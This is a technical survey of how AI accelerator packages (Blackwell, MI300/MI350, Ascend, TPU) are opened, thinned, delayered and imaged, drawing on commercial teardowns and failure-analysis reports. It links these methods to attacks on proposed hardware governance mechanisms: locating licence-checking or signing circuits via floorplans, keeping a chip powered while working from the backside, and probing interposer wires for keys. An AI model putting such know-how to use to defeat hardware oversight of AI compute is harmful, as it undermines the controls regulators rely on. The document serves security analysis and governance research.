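# Opening and Delayering Flip-Chip and 2.5D-Packaged AI Accelerators

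## What an AI accelerator package contains and why someone would take it apart

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use. It is sold as one chip, but the package holds several dies, each a separate piece of silicon cut from a wafer. One or more very large processor dies do the computing. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each made of thinned memory dies on top of a controller die, sit close enough to the processor dies that data travels only a few millimetres. Engineers call a package 2.5D when its dies sit side by side on a shared layer of fine wiring.

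Manufacturers take these packages apart to look for the cause of a failure, analysis companies to document a product for its maker's competitors, and security researchers or thieves to look for a secret stored on the chip. All of them have to reach circuits that lie between metal, resin and silicon, and the finest wires are thousands of times thinner than a hair.

In late 2026 the leading accelerators include NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin and AMD's MI350X and MI355X; Google and Amazon design their own. According to NVIDIA, Rubin has 336 billion transistors across two dies, each as large as the manufacturing tools allow, and up to 288 GB of memory in stacks twelve dies high. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each die at around 800 square millimetres, which works out to about 210 million transistors per square millimetre. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI350X Interconnect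 and Packaging Analysis* (2025) notes that the MI350X uses entirely new silicon and competes with NVIDIA's Blackwell-based B200.

### The package from top to bottom

AMD's earlier MI300 series is a better guide to the inside of a package because the company's engineers have published its construction in unusual detail. *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*, by the commercial teardown company TechInsights, gives the outer dimensions of the MI300X as 76.8 by 72.0 by 4.9 mm, roughly the area of a playing card.

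The cooler, a heatsink or liquid-cooled plate, comes off first. It presses on the package through a thermal interface material, which fills the air gaps between the two surfaces. Under the cooler is the heat spreader, or lid. Rubin's lids are large aluminium rectangles about the size of Blackwell's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time*. Some accelerators have no lid. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017* (2017) shows NVIDIA's older V100 without its cooler, with the die and memory stacks exposed and four "wings" beside them that help the package bear the pressure of the heatsink. Other lidless designs have a stiffener ring, a metal frame around the edge that keeps the base from bending.

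A second layer of thermal interface material joins the lid to the silicon. Buch (2024), in *3.5D Packaging for Heterogeneous Integration*, a set of AMD conference slides, gives the thermal resistance of such a layer as

θ = t/k + θ₁ + θ₂

where t is the layer's thickness, k is its conductivity, and the last two terms are the contact resistances at its two faces. AMD chose indium, a soft metal with a high k and a low melting point. The choice matters to anyone who opens the package, because a lid joined by metal across the whole processor area can pull on the silicon when it comes away.

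Designers take this trouble because accelerators use so much power. Die temperature equals coolant temperature plus power multiplied by total thermal resistance, according to a formula from the cooling company Frore that Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures* reproduces. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured* reported that NVIDIA's H100 draws up to 700 watts. At that power, every extra hundredth of a degree per watt makes the die 7 °C hotter. Frore also claims that removing the lid from a Rubin package dramatically lowers its thermal resistance. Frore has a product to sell, but its claim presupposes that an accelerator can still work without its lid.

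Silicon comes next, though in the MI300 series the uppermost piece contains no circuits. *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh et al., 2024), which describes the MI300A, a sister product of the MI300X, explains that this blank "carrier" silicon gives the assembly mechanical strength. The compute dies lie below it. AMD makes them on a 5 nm process and attaches them to four larger dies that hold cache memory and input/output circuits. A hybrid bond joins the two levels by fusing copper pads on both surfaces directly, without solder. The pads have a pitch (centre-to-centre distance) of 9 micrometres. An analyst must therefore get through the carrier and the compute dies to reach the lower dies.

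Eight HBM stacks sit along the edges. In packages of this type, a moulding compound, a hard resin containing mineral powder, usually fills the gaps between dies and stacks and leaves a level top surface.

All of this sits on the interposer, the layer that carries the fine wiring between dies. In the MI300 series, it is a slab of silicon without transistors. Very small solder joints called microbumps connect the dies to it at a pitch as fine as 35 micrometres. At that pitch, a square grid has about 816 joints per square millimetre, compared with about 12,300 for the 9-micrometre hybrid bonds, which is consistent with Buch's figure of more than fifteen times the density. Underfill, a hardened resin, surrounds the microbumps and spreads the stress caused by materials expanding by different amounts. It also glues the dies down, so they are hard to lift off intact.

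Manufacturers use silicon in the interposer because it can carry finer wires than other materials. AMD's *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures* (2024) gives 500 to 1,000 wires per millimetre in each layer for silicon and 220 to 250 for wiring built up in other materials. A full silicon interposer is expensive, and TSMC, which manufactures most of these products, offers three variants of its CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) packaging. CoWoS-S has a full silicon interposer, CoWoS-L has small silicon bridges only where dies exchange data, and CoWoS-R has organic wiring layers. NVIDIA used CoWoS-S for the A100 and H100, then switched to CoWoS-L to link Blackwell's two dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*, and a teardown later confirmed the change.

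Larger solder bumps join the interposer to the substrate below it, a laminate of resin and copper that spreads the connections out to match the contact spacing on a circuit board. More underfill surrounds these bumps.

### The reticle limit and the growth of packages

Accelerator makers use several dies partly because they cannot make a single die any larger. A lithography tool prints a circuit by projecting the pattern on a reticle onto the wafer, and one exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. A magazine article carried by Readly (2024) gives the area of the A100's die as 826 square millimetres and that of the H100's as 814, which is about 95 per cent of the limit. Interposers carry coarser patterns, and manufacturers can join several exposures to make a larger one. The MI300 series interposer covers 3.6 reticles, by Buch's account, or nearly 3,100 square millimetres.

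Accelerator packages are growing quickly. *Pascal GPU with NVLink* (Danskin and Foley) reports that NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 had a die of 610 square millimetres in a package 55 mm square. TSMC now produces 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages and plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and twenty HBM stacks (TSMC, 2026). An intermediate 9.5-reticle version should need a substrate of 120 by 150 mm, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. The reticle limit stops individual dies from growing with the package, so an analyst can expect more large dies per package, each still about 800 square millimetres, on a wider substrate that can warp more.

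### The die

Nearly all of a die's thickness is bulk silicon with no circuitry. A standard wafer starts about three quarters of a millimetre thick, although manufacturers often thin it before packaging. The transistors occupy a very shallow zone at one surface. The factory builds layers of copper wiring on top of the transistors, with insulator between the layers and vertical plugs called vias connecting them. The wiring stack is only some micrometres thick.

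The layers differ greatly in scale. Wires in the lowest metal layers connect neighbouring transistors, so they must be about as small as the transistors, and these layers are only tens of nanometres thick. Higher layers carry signals over longer distances and distribute power, and their features reach several hundred nanometres or more. A removal error that would barely mark an upper layer can destroy a lower one. A die 33 mm long is about a million times longer than a 30-nanometre layer is thick, so exposing that layer across the whole die is comparable to keeping a surface level to a millimetre over a kilometre.

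The names of manufacturing generations, or nodes, are a poor guide to these dimensions. The "5 nm" in a node's name doesn't refer to any particular measurement on the chip. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* took its figures for TSMC's N5 process from electron microscope images of an Apple A15 phone processor. The gates of neighbouring transistors were 51 nanometres apart, and the lowest metal layer had a pitch of 28 nanometres. Since a pitch includes a wire and the gap beside it, the wires are around 14 nanometres wide.

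Density claims mislead in a similar way. Analysts had multiplied the density of the older 7 nm process by TSMC's advertised improvement to get about 171 million transistors per square millimetre. Angstronomics calculated 137.6 million from the measured dimensions. TSMC had based its claim on the layout of a particular processor core, and such comparisons depend on the speed and area the designers choose. Real products can be even less dense. The H100, for example, averages around 92 million.

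The 3 nm label covers two processes, N3B and the later N3E. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) treats them as separate lineages with different design rules, and N3E has the looser gate pitch.

| TSMC process | Gate pitch (nm) | Finest metal pitch (nm) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 ("7 nm") | 57 | 40 | Angstronomics |
| N5 ("5 nm") | 51 | 28 | Angstronomics |
| N3B ("3 nm") | 45 | not disclosed | WikiChip Fuse |
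| N3E ("3 nm") | 48 | 23 | WikiChip Fuse |

Independent reporting supports part of this table. In *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, James reports that N3's gate pitch is 6 nanometres smaller than N5's, which matches the table's values of 45 and 51. The article also reports that N3E's memory cells are no smaller than N5's, so the on-chip memory in a "3 nm" processor may look much like its predecessor's under a microscope.

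Published counts of metal layers are harder to find. WikiChip Fuse estimates that N3B has 25 layers printed with extreme ultraviolet light and N3E has 19, and its percentages imply about 14 for N5. These counts include via layers and omit the coarser layers that can be printed with other light, so they don't give the number of metal layers an analyst would have to remove. Leading-edge logic chips generally have roughly 12 to 20 metal layers, depending on how many the designers choose to pay for. In practice, an analyst finds the number by cutting through a spare sample and counting the metal layers.

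### Why the back comes first

In a flip chip, the manufacturer mounts the die with its wiring towards the base. Solder joints can then cover the whole face of the die instead of only its edges, which gives short paths for signals and for hundreds of amperes of supply current. The bare silicon back of the die, called the backside, faces the cooler. Someone removing layers from above reaches the bulk silicon first, then the transistors, the finest wires, and finally the thick upper wiring.

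An analyst can work from the back in that order, or detach the die, turn it over and start from the thick wiring. Detaching the die means getting through solder and underfill, and it cuts every connection to the outside. Working from the back also allows some optical instruments to observe the transistors through the silicon if it is thin enough, because silicon is largely transparent to near-infrared light. Angstronomics expected TSMC to move power wiring to the back of the die in later members of its 2 nm family, so the back of those dies would no longer be bare.

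Whatever the direction, the work has four steps.

The first is decapsulation, which means opening the package by removing the lid, moulding compound or other packaging until the die is accessible, without cracking the die.

The second is to thin the silicon from the back while controlling the remaining silicon thickness, which is the distance between the new surface and the transistors. A large die mounted on other materials is rarely flat, so grinding it to a level plane leaves more silicon over some transistors than others.

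The third step, delayering, removes the wiring one layer at a time. It depends on planarity, meaning how closely the exposed surface follows a single layer, and on finding the endpoint, the point at which the wanted layer is exposed and removal should stop. If the surface tilts, one corner of the die shows one metal layer while the opposite corner shows the next.

The fourth step is imaging. Visible light has wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres and cannot resolve wires at a 28-nanometre pitch, so analysts use a scanning electron microscope (SEM). It images the surface in small tiles, and software joins the tiles into a picture of each layer. Imaging and delayering alternate until no layers remain. If the purpose is to recover the circuit, other software traces the wires and vias through the pictures and produces a netlist, a list of the circuit's gates and their connections.

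### Three aims that need different preparation

How well each step must go depends on the analyst's goal. The least demanding goal is to identify who made the memory, which node the processor uses, and how the dies connect. Yole Group's report on the H100 lists disassembly of the module, X-ray images, cross-sections, and analysis of the processor, memory, interposer and filler dies. A cross-section destroys the sample but needs only one good cut in the right place. Much of what outsiders know about nodes comes from this kind of work, because manufacturers disclose so little. SemiWiki complained that each of TSMC's two 3 nm papers gave only one critical pitch, and expected outside measurement to supply the rest.

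Recovering a circuit requires far more. The analyst needs every relevant layer over the whole area of interest, with the vias aligned from one layer to the next, because a missing via plug can change what a circuit computes. The chip does not have to survive, though. Dies of the same design have the same wiring, so a layer ruined on one sample can be recovered from another. The important factors are the price of each sample and the preparation yield, which is the share of samples still usable after a step.

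An attacker who needs the chip to keep running faces nearly the opposite problem. A small window over the right block may be enough, so the attacker does not have to strip the wiring across 800 square millimetres. But the power, clock signals and solder joints beneath the die must remain intact, with enough cooling for whatever the chip has to do during the attack. The attacker has to work from the back of the die. Spare samples help only with practice, because a cryptographic key may exist in one particular device and would be lost if its die cracked. Success rates for recovering circuits from sacrificed chips are therefore a poor guide to the odds of success on a live one, and vice versa.

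All three aims matter to AI governance because of proposals to build reporting and control functions into accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that would sign records of the computation they perform, limit which other chips they connect to, help establish their own location, or stop working without a current licence. These functions depend on keys and circuits inside hardware that the regulated party owns and can take to a laboratory, and the paper calls for protection against well-resourced physical attackers, possibly including states. *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also makes resistance to invasive attack a design requirement. It suggests that defenders could use teardown too, with inspectors comparing a published design with physical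 scans of randomly selected chips to look for hidden backdoors. The number of chips an attacker needs varies with the scheme. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices might bridge clusters that are supposed to stay separate, in which case an attacker could ruin many accelerators to obtain a handful that work and still succeed.

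## What commercial teardowns of shipping accelerators show

Teardown companies have opened most of the leading accelerators on the market. One of the best documented is NVIDIA's GB100, the processor package in the Blackwell B200. *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (TechInsights, 2025) describes a GB100 taken from an HGX B200, a server board that carries eight of these packages, inside a Supermicro server. The package contained two processor dies, each close to the reticle limit, beside eight stacks of HBM3E, an extended version of third-generation HBM.

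TechInsights (2025) identified SK hynix as the memory's manufacturer and found eight memory dies and a controller die in every stack. That makes 74 dies in one package, not counting the silicon bridges that identify it as CoWoS-L. TechInsights also calculated that each memory die holds 3 GB, 50% more than in the previous generation, by dividing NVIDIA's published maximum of 192 GB by 64 dies. The 3 GB figure therefore depends partly on NVIDIA's own specification.

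The next product was a floorplan, a map of which parts of a die hold processor cores, memory, interfaces and other blocks. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) covers a die labelled GB102-A01 and lists 208 billion transistors for it. That must be the total for the GPU's two dies, because Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) gives the same number for the whole Blackwell GPU, and a single die of at most 858 square millimetres would need at least 242 million transistors per square millimetre to hold that many. NVIDIA used TSMC's 4 nm process, a refinement of the 5 nm process that Angstronomics put at 137.6 million per square millimetre. Splitting the total between two dies gives a plausible density of about 121 million. Transistor totals usually come from the manufacturer, and a public teardown summary can mix such claims with measurements without distinguishing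 them.

Analysts have since examined the memory in more detail. For *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, TechInsights extracted a Micron stack of twelve memory dies from the B200's successor and studied it with cross-sections, X-rays, an SEM and delayering. The report covers the spacing of the connections, the density of the vertical wires through each die, the bonding materials, the underfill chemistry and how Micron cut the dies from their wafers.

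### What each technique can see

Yole Group's 2026 analysis *NVIDIA GB10 APU TSMC CoWoS-R* covers a smaller chip from NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer and identifies its packaging as CoWoS-R. Yole lists package opening, delayering, cross-sections, X-ray images, CT scans, and optical and electron microscopy. Yole needs several techniques because no single one covers both a package several centimetres wide and wires little more than ten nanometres wide.

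X-rays can image a closed package. Solder and copper absorb them more strongly than silicon and resin do, so the joints between dies stand out. A CT scanner combines X-ray views from many angles into a three-dimensional model, which lets an analyst count the dies in a stack and locate the joints before cutting anything. A scan of a whole package is much too coarse to show the finest wires.

A CT scan can help identify a die that nobody has exposed. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor by the research company SemiAnalysis. Some of the phones contained memory from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. The team inferred the size of the memory dies from a CT scan and found it consistent with the known density of one of CXMT's processes. The Kirin is far smaller than an accelerator and has no silicon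 interposer, but the article is unusually open about how such work is done, including what went wrong.

For a cross-section, the analyst cuts down through the sample and images the exposed edge, which shows the order and thickness of the layers and the pitch of the wires. In the Kirin, SemiAnalysis found 14 metal layers, with pitches from 32.5 nanometres at the bottom to 4,600 at the top. Wires in neighbouring layers run at right angles, so one cut shows the even-numbered layers end-on and the analyst needs a perpendicular cut to measure the odd-numbered ones. The smallest features require a transmission electron microscope (TEM), which passes electrons through a very thin slice. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark, TSMC 3nm) Process Analysis* (2026) examines the GB10's transistors and wiring with both SEM and TEM.

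A cross-section samples almost none of the die. Many of SemiAnalysis's images are 562.5 nanometres wide, while the Kirin die, at about 140 square millimetres, would be some 21,000 times as wide if it were square. Ahmad and Wagner describe their transistor dimensions as approximate because they come from "a handful of cuts", and say the middle wiring layers may include pitches they didn't sample. In a comparison chip made by TSMC, they measured about 43 nanometres for a layer they expected to be nearer 40, and attributed the difference to sparse wiring at that spot.

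In one cut, the team was aiming for logic in the Kirin's graphics processor but hit an adjacent block of memory. The odd pattern of transistors at first looked like an unfamiliar logic design, until a chemical analysis of the slice showed that it was memory. SemiAnalysis got some useful measurements from the mistake, but the same mistake would be a serious loss for someone with a single irreplaceable sample.

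A die photograph, by contrast, covers the whole die but shows little detail. Wiring hides the blocks from the front, so analysts usually remove it or photograph the die from the back. Memory arrays and repeated cores then stand out as regular shapes that an analyst can count and measure. One type of cache array in the Kirin occupies 0.0392 square millimetres, equivalent to a square 0.2 mm across, which is easy to see with an optical microscope. The circuits inside a block are harder to see. SemiAnalysis could not see any design changes in the Kirin's smallest processor cores from the photograph, although performance tests suggested that Huawei had made some.

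### AMD, Huawei and Google

AMD's accelerators are mechanically harder to take apart than NVIDIA's because the compute dies sit on top of other active dies. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI350X Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) covers both the compute die and the "active interposer die" beneath it. TechInsights took the package from a Supermicro server. Commercial analysts can therefore map both dies in a vertical stack, though TechInsights' public summary does not make clear whether they got both from one package or destroyed a separate package for each.

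Huawei's Ascend accelerators show how die photographs can mislead. Kurnalsalts, who publishes die photographs online, posted images of the compute dies in the original Ascend 910 and the later 910B. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the die area had grown from 456 to 666 square millimetres, while the number of cores had apparently fallen from 32 to 25. The article attributed the newer die to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and said the extra area likely reflected a process less dense than TSMC's. It acknowledged that larger cores could also explain the extra area, but described this as unlikely.

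The next model, the 910C, contains two compute dies, each like the 910B's, according to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had received a 910C and finished its initial analyses. By October its researchers had concluded from physical analysis that TSMC made the dies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This doesn't prove who made any particular 910B, but it considerably weakens the case for SMIC.

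The 910C work is also a rare case in which a teardown company disclosed examining more than one sample. The chips contained older HBM2E memory from both Samsung and SK Hynix, and a longer copy of the Bloomberg report adds that the two makers' parts came from different samples. Had TechInsights opened only one chip, it would have missed a supplier. SemiAnalysis found similar variation with the Kirin, where phones of the same model had memory from either Samsung or CXMT. This matters for Petrie and Aarne's proposal that inspectors scan randomly selected chips, because units sold under one name can differ inside for innocent reasons.

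Google's data-centre accelerators, called TPUs, are largely missing from public teardowns. Public information about the Ironwood TPU comes mostly from Google, which described two compute dies and eight HBM3E stacks in a conference presentation (Google, 2025). ServeTheHome later photographed an Ironwood package on display at a supercomputing conference, where the compute dies and all eight memory positions were visible without opening the package. For the older TPU v4, the packaging consultancy TechSearch International (2025) credits Google as its source. TechInsights' *Teardown-Backed Insights into How Hyperscalers Design Silicon for AI, HPC, and Cloud* advertises direct examination of cloud companies' silicon but does not publicly name the chips.

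The most likely explanation is that Google has mostly rented out computing time on its TPUs, whereas anyone with enough money can buy a server containing NVIDIA or AMD chips. Analysts do open Google's phone processors, which are sold in retail phones. TechInsights' *Google Tensor G4 Digital Floorplan Analysis* (2025) includes cross-sections, block summaries and a gate count for the chip in the Pixel 9. Keeping accelerators off the market may therefore delay outside analysis, but it is not evidence that the chips are physically harder to open.

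### Using a floorplan to find one block

Teardown firms routinely sell floorplans. TechInsights divides the MI300X's dies into logic, memory, input/output and analogue circuits and gives the area of each. It did the same for the GB10 in *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* (2026). Yole Group's *NVIDIA GPU H200 Hopper* identifies the main compute array, the memory interfaces, the shared cache, the links to other chips and the specialised acceleration units, and gives precise dimensions for the cores. Customers buy these reports to estimate what a chip costs to make and to see how a competitor has divided up its silicon.

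The same map helps someone recover or attack a single circuit. Coordinates measured on a destroyed chip apply to every other chip of the same design (in mirror image when the analyst works from the back). An analyst who knows where a block lies can thin, delayer and image a few square millimetres instead of 800, which saves most of the imaging time and makes it easier to keep the surface level. If a die has 25 copies of a core, the analyst needs to recover the circuit of only one.

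A floorplan makes some blocks easier to find than others. Memory arrays are recognisable by their regular pattern, and memory interfaces by their position along the edge beside the HBM stacks. Most other logic is laid out by software and looks like an even texture, with few visible boundaries between functions. The circuits that would check a licence or sign a record of computation are likely to be small patches of this logic, perhaps with some memory attached, and the public descriptions of these floorplans don't identify any. An attacker would probably have to combine the floorplan with other evidence, such as which parts of a working chip are active during a particular operation.

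### Samples, time and failures

Commercial teardowns leave little doubt that skilled laboratories can open accelerator packages and expose their dies, but they are much weaker evidence of how hard this is. TechInsights and Yole Group sell their full reports to customers, and the public summaries almost never include the number of samples destroyed. Each HGX B200 board carries eight packages, so a laboratory that buys one server has seven spares.

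Publication dates don't measure how long the lab work in a teardown took, because they don't separate hours at the bench from time spent waiting, writing or marketing. TechInsights' *Inside Blackwell* (2025) announced on 3 April that the company had secured a B200 and expected to find CoWoS-L inside. The first findings followed on 14 April and the floorplan on 15 May, which suggests about six weeks of work. But the summary of the packaging analysis, which already identifies CoWoS-L, is dated 5 March, so either the analysts started earlier than the announcement implies or one of the dates is wrong.

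The capability is also spreading. Yole Group's product list *Generative AI* includes teardown reports on the A100, H100, GH200 and HGX B200, as well as AMD's MI210. SemiAnalysis built its laboratory in Oregon in about a year and a half, and had sold teardowns of data-centre chips before publishing its work on the Kirin. According to DAC's *Semi Analysis* (2026), a notice for a talk at the Design Automation Conference, the laboratory has equipment for mechanical and chemical sample preparation, ion-beam cutting, X-ray tomography and several kinds of electron microscopy. A private company only a few years old could afford this substantial investment.

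None of these products is advertised as a full netlist. Yole Group lists delayering for the GB10, but its purpose is to show how TSMC made the chip. Good images of a few representative areas are enough for that. The gate count for Google's phone chip is a total and doesn't include the connections that determine what the gates do.

The chip also does not have to work after it is opened. TechInsights measured the performance of its complete B300 server before taking the memory apart. A company that needs only images can cut through power connections, crack a neighbouring die or lose a memory stack and still deliver its report. It also has no reason to publish failed attempts, so readers cannot tell from a finished analysis of the GB100 whether one package was opened cleanly or several were ruined along the way.

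## Case reports on opening lids, moulding compound and stacked memory

Failure-analysis laboratories publish more than teardown companies do about how they open packages. They need to find out why a particular chip failed, and a method that corrodes a joint or cracks a die can destroy the evidence or leave damage that looks like the original fault. Their case reports therefore pay close attention to damage caused by opening the package, and a few describe attempts that went wrong.

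### Removing the lid

Adhesive around the rim usually holds a lid to the substrate, along with the thermal interface material over the dies. If the interface material is a grease or a soft polymer, the rim adhesive provides most of the bond. Microchip's *Heat Sink Removal Procedure* covers packages with epoxy-bonded lids and warns that pulling, twisting or sliding off a stuck heatsink can bring the lid with it. Such a lid is therefore fairly easy to remove, but it can tilt as it comes free and dig an edge into the silicon, or a blade can slide in too far.

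Metal interfaces hold the die much more firmly. Semiconductor Engineering's *Engineering Reliable Heat Dissipation With Indium-Silver Thermal Interfaces* describes tests on a package 52.5 mm square with a die 25.6 mm square. The engineers coated the die and the lid with gold so the indium alloy between them would bond to both. Indium has a tensile strength of only a few megapascals, but the joint is large. At 2 megapascals, a joint covering two dies of 800 square millimetres each would take about 3,200 newtons to pull straight off, roughly the weight of 330 kilograms. Prying from one side takes much less force because the joint gives way a strip at a time, but it bends the brittle silicon die at the edge of the strip. Published measurements of the load on a die during lid removal are scarce, so this calculation is only a rough guide to the forces involved.

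Heating can loosen the lid while the bumps under the die stay solid, because indium melts at about 157 °C, well below the melting point of common solders. But heating also bends the package, because its materials expand by different amounts. In the indium tests, warpage between room temperature and 260 °C was greatest at the corners, and the alloys with the least silver had the most strain there when hot. Lids can be removed below 260 °C, so the bending should be smaller. Ageing may also make the lid slightly easier to remove. After 1,000 temperature cycles, some joints had begun to separate at the edges of the die, although all five alloys still covered more than 90 per cent of its area.

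A laboratory can also mill the metal lid away, which avoids pulling on the die. The operator has to stop the cut within the thin layer between the lid and the die.

Lidless packages don't need this step, but their dies have less protection. Foo, Ong and Tay (2010), of AMD's device analysis laboratory in Singapore, studied cracks in the exposed dies of lidless packages and found existing flaws in the silicon that had lowered its strength. Two dies that look the same may therefore tolerate different loads. The stiffener ring on such a package doesn't cover the dies, and an analyst has good reason to leave it on to keep the substrate flat. It can later obstruct a grinding or polishing tool that has to travel past the edge of the die.

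### Five ways through moulding compound

Hunt, Bader and colleagues (2021) explain in *Methods to Enable Fault Isolation on 2.5D Molded Interposer Packages* that moulding compound has a level top, which lets one heat spreader cover dies of different heights. The compound also strengthens the package by supporting the joints at the edges and corners of the dies, and it keeps out moisture. However, it covers the fine wiring on top of the interposer, which makes that wiring harder for an analyst to reach.

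| Method | What it removes | What it spares | Typical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical milling | Anything in the tool's path | Whatever the tool doesn't reach | Cracks, added stress |
| Laser ablation | Compound, and other materials if the beam reaches them | Areas outside the beam | Heat damage, debris, uneven depth |
| Wet chemistry | Resin | Bare silicon | Corroded copper, microbumps and substrate |
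| Conventional plasma with fluorine | Compound, quickly | Little, once the compound has gone | Etched silicon and protective layers, electrical damage from ions |
| Microwave-induced plasma | Resin and other organic material | Silicon, copper, solder and protective layers | Loss of organic coatings on the substrate |

Milling and laser ablation are fast, but neither stops by itself at the surface of a die. Milling can still be gentle enough for some parts. Engineers at Analog Devices report in *Selective Die Exposure in Multi-Chip Modules Using Mechanical Milling Technique* (2026) that they exposed chosen dies by milling and found no change in the modules' curve traces, which measure how current varies with voltage at a chip's contacts. A curve trace can reveal a broken or shorted connection, but it doesn't show that every circuit inside still works.

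Lasers have improved as their pulses have shortened, because a very short pulse removes material before much heat can spread. Mohammadi Anaei, May and colleagues removed the compound from an A15 package with a laser alone (*Correlative Laser–FIB/SEM Workflows for Metrology, Inspection, and Characterization of Advanced Microelectronics Packaging*). They report that damage reached less than about 150 nanometres into the material, but they measured it at the edges of cross-sections, not across the surface of an exposed die. Even 150 nanometres is more than five times the pitch of the finest wires in TSMC's N5 process. Several of the researchers work for Tescan, which sells the laser system.

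Acid dissolves resin quickly, but it works from the outside in, so the top die in a stack may spend far too long in the acid before the lower ones are exposed. A laser can shorten that exposure by removing most of the compound first. *Innovative Decapsulation Methodology for Multi-Stacked Die Devices* (2026), by engineers at the chip manufacturer onsemi, reports that on packages with three levels of dies this cut the time in acid by 98.9 per cent and ended the damage to bond pads. These were not AI parts, and most of the metal in a 2.5D package is copper or solder, which acid corrodes.

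Plasma is a gas that contains charged and highly reactive particles. In a conventional etcher, ions strike the whole sample and can damage circuits. Oxygen plasma turns resin into gas but works slowly on thick compound. Adding fluorine speeds up removal but also etches silicon and the passivation, the hard insulating layer that protects a chip's top wiring.

Microwave-induced plasma forms inside a tube at atmospheric pressure. Only a narrow stream of gas reaches the sample, carrying neutral oxygen atoms that react with the resin. The atoms leave the compound's mineral powder behind, so the machine washes the sample in an ultrasonic bath and repeats the cycle. Because the reaction is chemical and the oxygen barely affects silicon or most of the metals, etching nearly stops on its own when it reaches them.

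Most of the detailed claims for this method involve JIACO Instruments, a Dutch company that sells the machines. A JIACO sales engineer wrote 3D InCites' *Artifact Free Decapsulation of 2.5D and 3D Advanced Packages* (2021), which reports that chips remain fully functional after treatment. JIACO's evidence includes a microSD card that kept its stored data through the process, but a memory card is far simpler than an accelerator and draws very little power.

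### Published cases on 2.5D packages

Hunt and colleagues at GlobalFoundries, a contract chip manufacturer, describe the most informative case, partly because it includes a failure. Their module had a large test die, four smaller dies, a silicon interposer and a stiffener ring. A test circuit around the edge of the interposer had a break in it. Compound covered the circuit from above and the substrate blocked it from below, so the team first estimated the break's position by comparing the capacitance measured from each end.

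They then had to uncover it. Acid was unattractive because the compound extended to the interposer's edge, which made masking difficult, and the acid might have reached the substrate. Oxygen plasma took too long. Plasma with fluorine removed the compound in a few hours but also etched through the passivation and damaged the circuit they wanted to examine. They finally thinned the compound to 0.2 mm with a laser and removed the rest along one edge with microwave-induced plasma, in twelve cycles that took about 11 hours. The passivation survived, but some of the substrate's coating was lost.

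The team kept the module whole, since cutting it might have cracked the interposer or changed the defect. They soldered wires to contacts on its underside, scanned it in an electron microscope with an unusually large chamber, and traced the break to a single link. This is good evidence that passive wiring can still work after the process. It is much weaker evidence about a powered processor, because the module carried only a test die and the circuit under study contained no transistors.

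*Fast Etching of Molding Compound by an Ar/O2/CF4 Plasma*, an early paper on the microwave method, reports removing 0.35 mm of compound from a small package in six minutes, at least ten times faster than conventional plasma. In depth removed per minute, that is nearly 200 times faster than the 11-hour GlobalFoundries work. However, the early experiment used fluorine and a package only a few millimetres long, while a narrow stream of plasma has to sweep back and forth along a large interposer. Rates from small packages are therefore a poor guide to how long an accelerator would take.

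Only one public case names the AI accelerator that the analysts opened. In *Physical Security Assessment of Advanced Packaging Structures*, Biswas, Varshney and colleagues used microwave-induced plasma on NVIDIA's P100, an early CoWoS product. They removed the moulding compound from the narrow channel between the processor die and an HBM stack, exposing the interposer's surface. They argue that an attacker could probe the wires between processor and memory there to intercept data such as encryption keys.

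Their results fall well short of such an attack. The images suggested wiring beneath the interposer's surface, but reaching it would have meant removing more material. The microbumps stayed hidden because the gap under the dies was too narrow for enough plasma to get in. Biswas and colleagues state that the process leaves a chip's functions and data intact, but they did not test whether this P100 still worked. They list keeping a commercial chip electrically active as future research. Two of the authors work for JIACO.

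Other teams have reached microbumps by cutting towards them first. *Benefits of using a CF4-Free Microwave Induced Plasma (MIP) Spot Etch Process* (Distelhurst, Bader and colleagues, 2020) describes removing underfill from 2.5D modules, and 3D InCites credits this work for images of microbumps cleanly exposed in cross-section. *Advanced Package Sample Preparation Leveraging Precision CNC-based Milling* (Sanchez, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that NVIDIA's engineers have combined milling with microwave-induced plasma. According to Tibben's JIACO slides, *Microwave Induced Plasma (MIP) for sample preparation in semiconductor failure analysis* (2025), the engineers opened small areas from the bottom of the package, exposing joints between the substrate and the interposer in one case and microbumps between the interposer and a GPU die in another. Milling up through the substrate cuts power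 and signal connections, so the approach suits inspecting a particular joint better than attacking a running chip.

Intel has also worked with JIACO. *Microwave Induced Plasma Etching for Selective Organic and Silicon Deprocessing* (2026) describes one process for removing organic material and another for removing bulk silicon. Both preserved copper pads and the oxide insulation.

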